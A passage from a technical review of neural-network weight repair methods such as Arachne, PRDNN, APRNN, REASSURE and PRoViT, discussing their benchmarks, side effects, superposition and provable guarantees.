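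They measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC). With one altered weight, this is the share of the other weights that rank below it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has about 0.5. The averages over 30 runs were:

| Classifier | Outputs changed by the altered weight | AUC, Arachne | AUC, gradient loss alone | AUC, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
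| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Combining the two measures helped most on the clothing classifier, where the altered weight had the smallest effect. Even with an AUC of 0.9945, however, more than 400 weights rank above the altered one on average if the ranking covers all 79,400, and Arachne then changes only about eight. The test shows that the ranking is far better than chance, but not that the altered weight is usually among those Arachne changes.

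### Correcting one kind of confusion

In the main experiments, Sohn and colleagues repaired errors that arose naturally in training. They took each classifier's 30 most frequent confusions, such as shirts labelled as T-shirts, and repaired each one separately, holding out half of the test pictures.

The most common confusion on CIFAR-10 was labelling cats as dogs. Arachne's patches corrected 83% of these errors in the repair set (86 pictures on average) and 71% in the held-out half (74 pictures). For shirts labelled as T-shirts, the rates were 75% and 59%, and for the most common confusion between traffic signs they were 53% and 47%. The patches overfitted somewhat, but most of their effect carried over to the held-out pictures.

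Less frequent confusions gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures. Across the top 30, the held-out repair rate averaged 79% of the rate on the repair set for CIFAR-10 and 71% for clothing. These averages exclude three clothing confusions that Arachne could not repair at all; CIFAR-10 had none. The traffic-sign results varied widely, probably because even the most common confusions had only 10 to 20 examples in each half. Arachne removed all 13 errors of one kind from the repair set and 11 from the held-out half, but another kind became slightly more frequent.

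That last result is listed as a repair rate of −8%, but a share of corrected inputs can't be negative. The repair rate evidently measures the reduction in errors of the targeted kind. A cat that the network classified as a dog before the repair and as a frog afterward would therefore also count as a success, so the share of cats actually corrected may be lower than 71%.

Sohn and colleagues also tested Arachne on a text classifier that sorts messages about airlines into positive, negative and neutral. They targeted the error of calling a complaint neutral, which became less frequent on held-out messages as well. The people who labelled the messages had recorded how sure they were of each label, and they were surer about the messages Arachne corrected than about those it didn't. Some of the remaining "errors" may therefore be ambiguous messages. The experiment covers only one small network,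 but it is some evidence that the method isn't limited to images.

### How does Arachne compare with Apricot and with further training?

Apricot is an earlier repair method that changes all of a network's weights. It trains several copies of the network, each on part of the training data. For an input that the original network gets wrong, it compares the copies that get it right with those that don't, and moves the original weights towards those of the successful copies. It then trains the network further and repeats the process.

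Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with Apricot on five image classifiers, targeting the three most common confusions of each. On held-out images, Arachne removed an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors, while Apricot removed 10.2%. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes to repair a classifier's most common confusion, and Apricot took about 1.5 to 9.5 hours.

Sohn and colleagues altered Apricot for the comparison, so the results don't show it at its best. They made it adjust the weights only for the targeted confusion rather than for every error, cut the training in each round from 20 passes over the data to five, and stopped it after 100 batches without improvement. They ran Apricot once per confusion and Arachne 30 times. The gap between the two methods comes mostly from the CIFAR-10 classifiers, and Apricot changed nothing on two of those. On clothing and traffic signs, the two methods usually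 did about equally well.

Apricot is designed to raise overall accuracy, and it raised the third CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 76.4% to between 77.6% and 78.7%. Arachne lowered the same network's accuracy to between 74.0% and 75.3%. It reduced test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, often by less than one percentage point.

The journal version also includes a "retraining" baseline, which almost never reduced the targeted errors. But in this baseline Sohn and colleagues fine-tuned only the ten or so weights that Arachne had selected and froze the rest of the network, so its failure is not evidence about retraining the whole network. It does suggest that differential evolution finds better values than gradient training does when so few weights may change. Sohn and colleagues think this is because the loss varies too unevenly with these weights for gradients to be a good guide.

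The 2019 preprint has a fairer comparison, although Sohn and colleagues themselves call its retraining method too simple. They gave both methods the same five negative and 200 positive inputs from the training data, and continued training the network on these until its test accuracy began to drop. The targets were again the commonest confusions, and the averages on test pictures were:

| | Corrected | Broken | Targeted class corrected | Confused class broken |
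|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106 | 98 | 90 cats | 51 dogs |
| CIFAR-10, further training | 549 | 452 | 200 cats | 92 dogs |
| Clothing, Arachne | 67 | 89 | 38 shirts | 47 T-shirts |
| Clothing, further training | 141 | 122 | 57 shirts | 36 T-shirts |

Further training fixed more misclassifications than it caused, and it corrected more of the targeted class than Arachne did. It also affected other categories much more. On CIFAR-10, it made the classifier mislabel about 80 pictures of cars and 89 of horses that it had previously labelled correctly, though these were unrelated to the confusion between cats and dogs. Sohn and colleagues had deliberately stopped the original training early in this experiment, so any extra training was likely to help. Even so, the results are evidence against Arachne being generally better at correcting a chosen error. Its advantage here was that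 it changed fewer unrelated answers.

### What did the repairs break?

According to the preprint, a patch shifts the network's "internal priority" and teaches it nothing new. The experiments with different values of α support this. With α at 10, the repair for cats labelled as dogs raised accuracy on cats by about 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by about 37. The held-out half has roughly 500 pictures of each animal, so the network classified about 200 more cats correctly and about 185 more dogs incorrectly. Only about 100 of these cats had originally been labelled as dogs, so the patch must have made the network more likely to answer "cat" in general, including for cats it had mistaken for something other than dogs.

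With α at 1, both the benefit and the damage were much smaller. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 on dogs. The clothing classifier showed the same pattern. With α at 10, its accuracy on held-out pictures rose by about 19 points for shirts and fell by about 24 for T-shirts, while with α at 1 neither changed by more than one point.

Sohn and colleagues also tested Arachne on a random tenth of all test errors, which could be of any kind. This was harder, and Arachne corrected only 10.8% of the chosen errors on CIFAR-10, 8.7% on clothing and 13.0% on traffic signs. These rates are for inputs that Arachne used for the repair, because the experiment drew its repair set from the whole test set.

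For CIFAR-10, the journal version reports two break rates for this experiment, 0.3% in the text and 3.1% in the table. The other figures support the table. The network classified about 7,250 test pictures correctly before the repair, so a break rate of 3.1% means about 225 new errors. The patch corrected 7.4% of the network's errors, or about 205. The net loss is then about 20 correct answers, close to the reported average loss of 14.4. With a break rate of 0.3%, the network would have gained about 180 correct answers.

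The same experiment gives the best evidence that the choice of weights matters. When Sohn and colleagues chose weights by gradient loss alone, the CIFAR-10 patches corrected slightly more of the chosen errors, 13.6%, but the net loss rose to 103 pictures. With randomly chosen weights, the patches hardly changed the network. Sohn and colleagues suspect that selecting by gradient loss alone includes some weights with little influence on the output, which then need large changes that disrupt the network's output on other inputs.

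In an experiment on fairness, Sohn and colleagues trained a classifier to label portraits as male or female, using a collection in which only 22% of the pictures show women. On held-out pictures, it mislabeled 13.2% of the women and 2.7% of the men. They then ran Arachne with 18 misclassified pictures of women as negative inputs and α set to 2. The error rate fell to 11.5% for women and rose to 5.6% for men.

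The gap between the two groups narrowed from 10.5 points to 5.9, but mostly because the classifier got worse at recognizing men. In a thousand pictures with the same proportion of women as the collection, the repaired classifier would recognize about four more women and misclassify about 22 more men. Sohn and colleagues argue that quick rebalancing may be necessary even if overall accuracy falls. That may be true in some applications, but a repair that helps so few women is hard to justify on these numbers.

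Small losses also add up over repeated repairs. In the preprint, Sohn and colleagues took a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier and tried to repair 20 errors one after another, keeping each successful patch. Fifteen attempts succeeded, and accuracy on the held-out half of the test pictures fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. Individual patches varied in their effects. One that corrected a horse labelled as a car also corrected more than 30 unseen pictures and raised overall accuracy, although the classifier got somewhat worse at recognizing deer. Another, for a deer labelled as a bird, disrupted many categories. For these reasons, Sohn and colleagues recommend using such patches only until the network can be properly retrained.

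### Later search methods

Later methods mostly keep the two steps but choose the weights differently. For example, Kim and colleagues describe NeuRecover as using a record of how the weights changed during training.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CARE, a method that uses a causal test to choose whole neurons to repair. For each neuron it considers, CARE holds the activation at a fixed value, runs a sample of inputs and measures how much unwanted behaviour results on average. It then selects the top 10% of these neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimization. On three image classifiers with backdoors, CARE lowered the attack success rate from over 98% to under 1%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. Adjusting the same number of random neurons reduced attack success by only about 6%. However, the search and the final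 measurement both used the test pictures with a reconstructed trigger, so these figures don't show how the repaired networks would respond to new pictures or to the attacker's actual trigger.

SHARPEN, introduced in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), ranks neurons by approximate Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average difference the player makes when joining the others, taken over every possible order of joining. To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN compares each neuron's contribution in the faulty network with its contribution in a clean copy, which the owner of a backdoored network may not have. It then searches for new weights with a method that learns which changes work well together. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, SHARPEN reduced attack success on held-out pictures by an average of 98.7% across three kinds of backdoor,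 and accuracy fell by about 1%. Repairs took 80 seconds on average, compared with almost four hours for CARE. On a larger network, though, one repair reduced accuracy by 11.3%. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also ranks neurons by Shapley values, but its search treats correcting the defect and preserving performance as separate objectives instead of combining them into one score.

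## Why does a change of weights reach inputs that a code patch would leave alone?

When Arachne repaired a classifier that mislabelled some cats as dogs, the classifier became worse at recognizing dogs. A network with just two neurons can show how such side effects arise.

### A condition in code and a weight in a layer

In the shop example, changing `>` to `>=` affects only orders of exactly ten items, because the two comparisons give the same result for every other number. Angelix's patch for Heartbleed adds a condition, so the program behaves differently only for messages that fail it.

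The last layer of a classifier has no such condition. It calculates a score for each category *c*:

$$s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,a_j$$

The score for category *c* includes the term $w_{c,j} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron *j* and $w_{c,j}$ is the weight from that neuron to the category. The network outputs the category with the highest score. If a repair changes this weight by Δ*w*, the category's score changes by Δ*w* × $a_j$ on every input where $a_j$ is not zero.

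In many networks, a neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, and so passes nothing on. This works a little like an `if` statement, but nobody wrote the condition to fit the error. The neuron can activate on inputs the network gets right as well as those it gets wrong.

Changing a score does not always change the answer, because the winning category may be far enough ahead to win anyway. In the localization test by Sohn and colleagues, altering one weight changed very few answers about clothing, but in every run it changed more than 4% of answers about traffic signs.

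The number of weights in a patch is therefore a poor guide to how far its effects reach. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that limiting a repair to a few weights restricts the structure of the change but not its effect on the outputs. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, object to methods that only minimize the change in weights, because even a tiny change can make correct answers wrong. Their method also tries to keep the network's original loss low.

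### Three inputs that no last-layer patch can satisfy

Suppose a network has two categories, A and B, and its last layer receives two activations. The weights are (1, 1) for A and (2, 1) for B. An input with activations (1, 2) belongs to A, but A scores 1 + 2 = 3 and B scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the network answers B. Two other inputs, with activations (1, 3) and (2, 1), belong to B, and the network gets them right. The table shows A's scores before the repair and after two attempts at it:

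| Activations | Correct answer | B's score | A's score, weights (1, 1) | A's score, weights (1, 1.6) | A's score, weights (2.25, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.05 |
| (1, 3) | B | 5 | 4 | **5.8** | 4.95 |
| (2, 1) | B | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | **5.4** |

Raising A's second weight to 1.6 corrects (1, 2) but breaks (1, 3). The change adds 1.2 to A's score on (1, 2) and 1.8 on (1, 3), because (1, 3) activates the second neuron more strongly. The weights (2.25, 0.9) correct (1, 2) by relying on the first neuron instead. They keep (1, 3) correct but break (2, 1), where the first neuron's activation is twice as high as on (1, 2).

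No other values would work. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be A's weights minus B's, so that the network answers A when $d_1a_1 + d_2a_2$ is positive and B when it is negative. The activations of the three inputs are related:

$$(1, 2) = 0.6\,(1, 3) + 0.2\,(2, 1)$$

The difference between the two scores on (1, 2) is therefore 0.6 times the difference on (1, 3) plus 0.2 times the difference on (2, 1). If B wins on both of those inputs, both differences are negative, so B must also win on (1, 2). This is true whether the repair changes A's weights, B's or both.

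A program could handle the case with one extra line that returns A when the activations are exactly (1, 2). Some repair methods add a condition like this to a network, but they have to add new neurons to do so.

### What a bias or an earlier layer would change

A bias is a constant added to a category's score. If A had weights of (0, 0) and a bias of 4.5, it would score 4.5 on every input. That beats B's 4 on (1, 2) and loses to B's 5 on the other two inputs, so all three answers would be right. But a bias shifts the score on every input, even where both activations are zero. The original network labelled an input with activations (1, 1) as B, by 3 to 2, and the changed network would label it A, by 4.5 to 3. A bias doesn't always help, either. If the input to correct had activations (1.5, 2), halfway between (1, 3) and (2, 1), no straight boundary could separate it from both.

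A change to an earlier layer alters the activations. Suppose it turned (1, 2) into (1, 4) and left the activations for the other two inputs unchanged. A's weights could then be (−1.5, 2), which would give A 6.5 against B's 6 on the corrected input, 4.5 against 5 on (1, 3) and −1 against 5 on (2, 1). This requires the earlier layer to receive a signal present in the wrongly labelled input and absent from the other two. The change would also affect every other input with that signal, and it would feed into the scores of all categories instead of one.

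A repair has more freedom in a real network than in this example. With 100 activations, a last-layer patch can shift a category's score by a different chosen amount on each of up to 100 inputs, provided no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. But Arachne changes far fewer than 100 weights and has thousands of correct answers to preserve. The repair can still work because most correct answers lead by enough that a small shift in scores doesn't change them.

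### Why neurons serve several purposes

The three inputs conflict because they use the same two neurons. Neurons in trained networks also have several uses. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". Researchers describe each feature as a direction, a list of numbers giving how much the feature raises or lowers each neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. For example, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a neuron in a model of images and text that responds most to squares, circles and the colour pink.

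A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, roughly its number of neurons. Some features must therefore share neurons. This does little harm as long as few features are present in any one input, because overlapping features then rarely interfere.

A clean repair is harder when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features of clothes: a collar with direction (1, 0), a zip with (0, 1) and stripes with (0.7, 0.7). A repair adds *a* to the weight from the first neuron to the category "shirt" and *b* to the weight from the second. The score for "shirt" then changes by *a* for a collar, *b* for a zip and 0.7(*a* + *b*) for stripes. To leave stripes alone, *b* has to equal −*a*, but then the score changes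 as much for zips as for collars, in the opposite direction, so no change to these two weights affects collars alone.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from this geometry that an edit to a weight matrix cannot be both fully local and fully general when the matrix stores more features than it has dimensions, although editing can still be useful.

Experiments on language models support the idea that overlap causes side effects. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, studied pairs of features in two small models that had unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Pushing the activations along one feature's direction shifted the predicted next words towards the other feature, and more overlap generally meant a larger shift. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, changed the weights instead of the activations. Making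 a model forget one person or brand also damaged its knowledge of others with overlapping representations, even when there was no obvious connection between them. Other knowledge was mostly unaffected.

But polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that random starting weights can place several features on one neuron even when the network has spare neurons, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that some neurons counted as evidence respond only to the form of a word that has several meanings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. There is also little direct evidence that superposition explains the side effects of repairs to image classifiers.

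Two features can share the same two neurons and still have directions at right angles, such as (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Changing the weight on either neuron alone affects both features. But adding 0.8*a* to the first weight and 0.6*a* to the second changes the score by *a* for the first feature and by nothing for the second. Changing both weights together therefore has fewer side effects here than changing one, so a method that changes as few weights as possible may miss the better repair.

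### Can a neuron be responsible for an error?

If neurons have several uses, a neuron that contributes to an error probably contributes to many correct answers too. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the 3,000 neurons most closely tied to each of twelve kinds of fact, such as who someone's mother is. The sets overlapped, and switching off the neurons found for one kind of fact often affected other kinds too. Arachne therefore also takes correct answers into account when it ranks weights.

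Changing a network's important weights may do more harm than changing others. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines single weights with an unusually large effect on language models. In one model, setting a few of them to zero reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained only the 4,096 largest weights, accuracy fell to 26%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers, it rose to 64%. They attribute the drop to changing the important weights in isolation, which disrupts their relationship with the rest of the network.

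Other weights can change a great deal without much effect. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tested three strengths of damage by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. Only the strongest made the model clearly less accurate.

A recovered feature may be a better unit for repair than a neuron. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a second network to rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of many candidate features. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text, using data in which gender alone gave the right answer. A person read descriptions of the 67 features that mattered most and switched off 55 that were unrelated to profession. Shi and colleagues report that this raised accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off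 55 random features made no difference.

When the researchers used balanced data to choose what to remove, removing features reached 62.9% and removing neurons reached 41.5%, but they also switched off the neurons in a different way. The method changes activations while the model runs, so it does not produce a weight patch. It also needs someone who already knows what the classifier should ignore.

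### Shared weights also spread corrections

The sharing that causes side effects also lets a patch correct errors that were not used to build it. In the example with two categories, the weights (1, 1.6) make the network answer A whenever the second activation is more than about 1.67 times the first. That breaks (1, 3) but corrects every unseen input in this range that belongs to A. A line of code that recognizes one picture would correct only that picture. Arachne's patches worked on held-out cats because those cats activated some of the same neurons as the cats in the repair set.

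Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, found the same effect in a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. In some situations it recommended a weak left turn towards the other aircraft. When they changed a few weights to correct the advice in one set of situations, the advice sometimes improved in others too. They warn that without the original training data it is difficult to make sure a patch has not worsened the network's behaviour elsewhere.

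A patch generalizes well if the network makes the same error on most of the inputs that activate the patched neurons. If the network gets many of those inputs right by only a small margin, the patch introduces new errors.

### Code changes can spread too

Code patches are not always local. Suppose the shop's checkout, invoice and refund pages all call the `discount` function. Correcting it changes all three, and if the refund page already compensated for the missing discount on ten items, it will now calculate those refunds incorrectly. Global state, such as a setting that many functions read, can spread a change further. Some of the agents' patches for SWE-bench probably broke behaviour they were not meant to affect.

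The difference is partly one of degree, but programmers have better ways to find out what a change will affect. They can search for every call to `discount` and often read the conditions under which each one runs. For a weight, the nearest equivalent is to run the network on a collection of inputs and record which ones activate the neuron, but this doesn't show which inputs outside the collection would activate it.

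| | Code repair | Weight repair |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the fault lie? | Usually in particular statements that someone wrote | Often in the joint effect of many weights, with no single faulty one |
| What does the tool search? | Deletions, copied statements, new expressions or newly written code | New numerical values for selected weights |
| What serves as the specification? | Tests, sometimes with a description of the problem or formal conditions | Negative and positive inputs with correct labels, sometimes rules for a whole range of inputs |
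| How do people check a patch? | They run the tests and review the code; a proof is rare | They measure repair and break rates on held-out inputs; a proof is possible in some cases |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, although its wider effects may be hard to see | The numbers are readable, but they do not show which answers will change |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by restoring the old text, unless later code depends on the patch | Yes, by restoring saved weights, unless later patches depend on the change |

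Both kinds of repair can overfit their specification, but a reviewer is more likely to notice it in code. The reviewer can see an early `return` or a missing safety check in the text of a patch, whereas a weight that changes from 0.31 to 0.52 looks the same whether the repair corrects the error in general or only on the images in the repair set.

Anyone who kept the old values can easily undo a weight patch, and it may also be possible without them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined edits that replace one fact in a language model with another. The researchers built a single mask that acts on the same weight positions for every fact. It reversed more than 80% of the edits used to build it and 70% of others, so the edits had hidden many of the original facts without erasing them.

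## Can a repair of weights be guaranteed?

A computer can prove what a repaired network will output for some inputs, even though nobody can tell which outputs a weight patch will change by reading it. The methods that do this are the counterpart of SemFix and Angelix, which turn tests into conditions and use a solver to find an expression that meets them. In network repair, the solver finds weights instead, and each condition requires the network to classify a given input correctly. *NNrepair* (2021) uses this approach on the last layer or an earlier one.

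### Repair as a set of inequalities

The last layer is the easy case. Suppose the repair adds $\Delta_{c,j}$ to the weight from neuron *j* to category *c*. An input with activations $a_j$ gets the answer *c* if, for every other category *k*,

$$\sum_j (w_{c,j}+\Delta_{c,j})\,a_j > \sum_j (w_{k,j}+\Delta_{k,j})\,a_j$$

The activations are known because the repair does not change the earlier layers. Each unknown change is therefore only multiplied by a constant, so the condition is linear. A linear program minimizes a quantity under linear conditions, and standard software can solve very large linear programs.

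Changing an earlier layer is harder. In most of the networks in this research, a neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative (the ReLU function). Changing a weight can alter how much a neuron passes on and whether it passes on anything, so the formula for the scores changes as neurons switch on and off. Even for a single layer, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, note that an earlier method that tackled the problem directly ran for a few days and could repair only three inputs of an aircraft network.

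The difficulty disappears if every neuron's on/off state for a given input is fixed. Each neuron then either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so the rest of the calculation consists of additions and multiplications by known weights. As long as only one layer's weights may change, no unknown multiplies another, and the scores are again linear in the changes:

$$s(x;\Delta) = s(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

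Here $s(x)$ is the list of original scores for input *x*, and $J_x$ is a table of how fast each score changes with each weight in the chosen layer. The complete program is:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert\Delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_c(x;\Delta) > s_k(x;\Delta)$$

for every input *x* in the repair set, where *c* is its correct category and *k* is any other. The size $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ can be the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs, or the largest single change.

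### Keeping the on/off pattern fixed

The method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, PRDNN, fixes the pattern by splitting the network into two channels. They illustrate it with a small network that has a single input. For positive *x*, the network calculates

$$y = -\max(0,\,x) + \max(0,\,x-1)$$

It outputs −0.5 for *x* = 0.5, where the second neuron is off, and −1 for *x* = 1.5, where both neurons are on. The repair should bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes to the weights on *x* in the two neurons. With the on/off pattern unchanged, the conditions are:

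$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_1 \le -0.8$$

$$-0.2 \le -1 - 1.5\Delta_1 + 1.5\Delta_2 \le 0$$

The smallest solution raises the first weight from 1 to 1.6 and the second from 1 to about 2.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

In an ordinary network, these weights would fail because at *x* = 0.5 the second neuron would receive 2.13 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.07 and switch on, raising the output to −0.73. PRDNN therefore runs two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The other uses the new weights but follows the first copy's on/off pattern, so its second neuron stays off at *x* = 0.5.

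This can make the output jump, so that two almost identical inputs get very different answers, a side effect Fu and Li object to. In the example, the output is about −1.6 just below *x* = 1 and about −0.47 just above it, because the second neuron switches on at its old threshold with a much larger weight.

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which keeps a single ordinary network. It adds conditions to the linear program that keep each neuron's input on a chosen side of zero. In the example, the second neuron must stay off at *x* = 0.5. One solution sets its weight to 2.3 and lowers its bias from −1 to −1.2. The neuron then receives −0.05 at *x* = 0.5 and stays off, and the two outputs are −0.8 and −0.15. The extra conditions rule out some repairs, but APRNN can also change the biases of all later layers, and the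 program stays linear because biases are only added.

If the conditions contradict each other, as for the three inputs in the previous section, the solver reports that there is no solution. For PRDNN, this proves that no change to the chosen layer of the two-channel network would work, whereas fine-tuning that fails might have succeeded with other settings. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair an image classifier with about 728,000 weights so that it would classify 752 difficult photographs correctly. PRDNN found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last.

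The best of these repairs took eight and a half minutes. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network until it got all 752 right lowered it by 13 to 15 points. The comparison somewhat favours PRDNN, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose which layer to repair based on the network's accuracy on those same photographs.

### From listed inputs to whole regions

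A linear program can also cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output of the small network should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every *x* from 0.5 to 1.5. Between points where a neuron switches on or off, the output is a straight line, so it stays within the limits if both ends do. The second neuron switches on at *x* = 1, so the program needs conditions at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Reducing the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0.8 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at these points, so the output is within the limits across the whole interval. Conditions at 0.5 and 1.5 alone would not be enough, because a weight of 0.86 would meet both but give an output of −0.86 at *x* = 1.

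With more inputs, the straight pieces become flat-sided regions and their ends become corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur first used this idea in their 2019 work on the aircraft network that sometimes advised turning towards another aircraft. They specified where the advice should change and where it should stay the same, turned this into conditions at corner points, and looked for weight changes that would satisfy as many of them as possible. A general-purpose solver was too slow, so they calculated the best change to one weight exactly, then repeated the step for other weights. A few rounds improved the advice substantially, but the procedure did not guarantee that every condition would hold.

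The later linear program requires all of them to hold. For one network from the same family of aircraft systems, with 13,350 weights, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten planes through the space of possible situations on which the network broke a safety rule. PRDNN repaired all ten in 21 seconds, using more than 150,000 corner points. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other situations in which the network had broken the rule, and it introduced no errors in another 5,466 that the network had handled correctly. However, the repair worked only on the last layer, because the linear program had no solution for any other layer.

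PRDNN has to find every flat piece inside a region, which is practical only for lines and planes. APRNN needs only the region's corners, because it requires them all to share one on/off pattern, which turns the whole region into a single flat piece. Tao and colleagues divided all the valid inputs covered by five safety rules into 27,600 small regions and repaired the aircraft network on all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies the five rules for all of those inputs.

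That is feasible because the aircraft network has only five inputs. A box in *d* dimensions has $2^d$ corners, and a small picture of a digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. When Tao and colleagues let some of the pixels vary, APRNN could handle at most 16. The box then had 65,536 corners, and the repair took more than three and a half hours.

### Patches with a condition

PRDNN and APRNN change weights that also affect the outputs for other inputs, so they can still cause side effects outside the repaired points and regions. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds new neurons that act only under a condition, like an `if` statement in a code patch.

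For each wrongly classified input, REASSURE finds the region of inputs that share its on/off pattern. In the small network, the input 0.5 belongs to the region from 0 to 1. A linear program then finds the smallest correction that works throughout the region. REASSURE also adds a guard, a small network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. If the correction is to subtract 0.3 and the guard's steepness is 10, the patch subtracts the full 0.3 for inputs from 0 to 1, tapers off on either side and does nothing below −0.1 or above 1.1.

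The taper avoids the jumps that PRDNN can cause. Fu and Li prove that, with a steep enough guard, a patch does not change the output in regions that do not touch the repaired one, and does not make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. In their test on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds and broke none of 79 correct regions. The network's accuracy hardly changed, while PRDNN's repair of the same regions reduced it from about 98% to 86%.

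Every repaired region needs its own guard, and larger networks need larger guards. On the simplified aircraft network, each repair added only about 66 parameters (weights and biases). But Tao and colleagues calculate that each repair of a small digit classifier with 89,610 parameters would add 164,851, more than the classifier has. They also used REASSURE to repair 500 regions of a somewhat larger digit classifier, which grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million and then took a minute to classify one picture.

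Larger regions reduce the number of patches needed. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, which repairs a network's classification of all pictures that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. It does not use corners. A verification program calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong category's score could exceed the right one's anywhere in the region. The limit may be too high but is never too low. PatchPro trains a small additional network, called a patch module, to lower the limit until no wrong category can outscore the right one. If training stalls, it splits the region and tries again on the parts.

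An indicator checks whether an input lies in a repaired region and, if so, switches on the matching module. Chi and colleagues report proven repairs in 100% of cases on several datasets with high-dimensional inputs. For inputs outside every repaired region, the indicator picks modules by a rule of thumb, and the proof doesn't apply.

*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guarded patch for the opposite purpose, to make a network forget a training example when the person it came from withdraws it. The patch makes the network misclassify that example, which an outside auditor can easily check, and a theorem guarantees that the answers for the remaining training data stay the same. But the original weights remain, so anyone who removes the patch gets the old network back. The guarantee therefore covers the network's answers and does not show that the information is gone.

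### Repairing thousands of images at once

Vision transformers are image classifiers that divide a picture into small squares and calculate how the squares relate to each other. Their inner layers use functions that, unlike ReLU, are not made of linear pieces, but their last layer is linear. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur therefore restrict their method, PRoViT, to that layer.

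Even for the last layer, the full linear program is large. With 768 activations and 1,000 categories, it has 769,000 unknown weights and biases, and each picture adds 999 conditions. PRoViT changes only the weights and biases of categories that occur in the repair set. If there are four such categories, 3,076 unknowns remain. For each picture, the correct category's new score must be higher than the new scores of the other three and higher than the best score in the original network. The last condition covers all 996 unchanged categories at once.

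On a repair set of 700 pictures, this reduced the time from almost eight hours to under four and a half minutes, and the full program ran out of memory on larger sets. PRoViT's largest repair in the main experiments covered 10,000 pictures in 20 categories, with fog, frost, snow or added brightness. On one of the two transformers tested, this repair took 52 minutes, raised accuracy on other pictures of the same kinds by about 32 points, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.02 points. Fine-tuning the last layer before solving the linear program increased the gain to 38 points and the drop to 0.74.

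The 10,000 pictures were variations on only 100 photographs, which makes the size of the repair set less impressive but the gain on other photographs more so. The loss is a net change in accuracy, not a break rate. Nawas and colleagues measured it on 50,000 photographs, so a repair that corrected 500 and broke 510 would show the same 0.02-point loss.

Nawas and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the same transformers, which destroyed nearly all of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. This is a weak comparison, because the repair set contained pictures from as few as four of the 1,000 categories and nothing to preserve accuracy on the others. The method also works less well on some kinds of network. With a repair set of 2,000 pictures, the linear program lowered the accuracy of ResNet152, an older type of image classifier, by 11 points on ordinary photographs. They leave the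 reason to future work.

### What the guarantee covers

A method can meet the guarantee without correcting any other input. Tao and colleagues showed this by repairing a digit classifier on 100 foggy pictures with four methods. One was a lookup table, which stores the 100 pictures with their correct answers and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. All four got all 100 pictures right, but they differed on other pictures:

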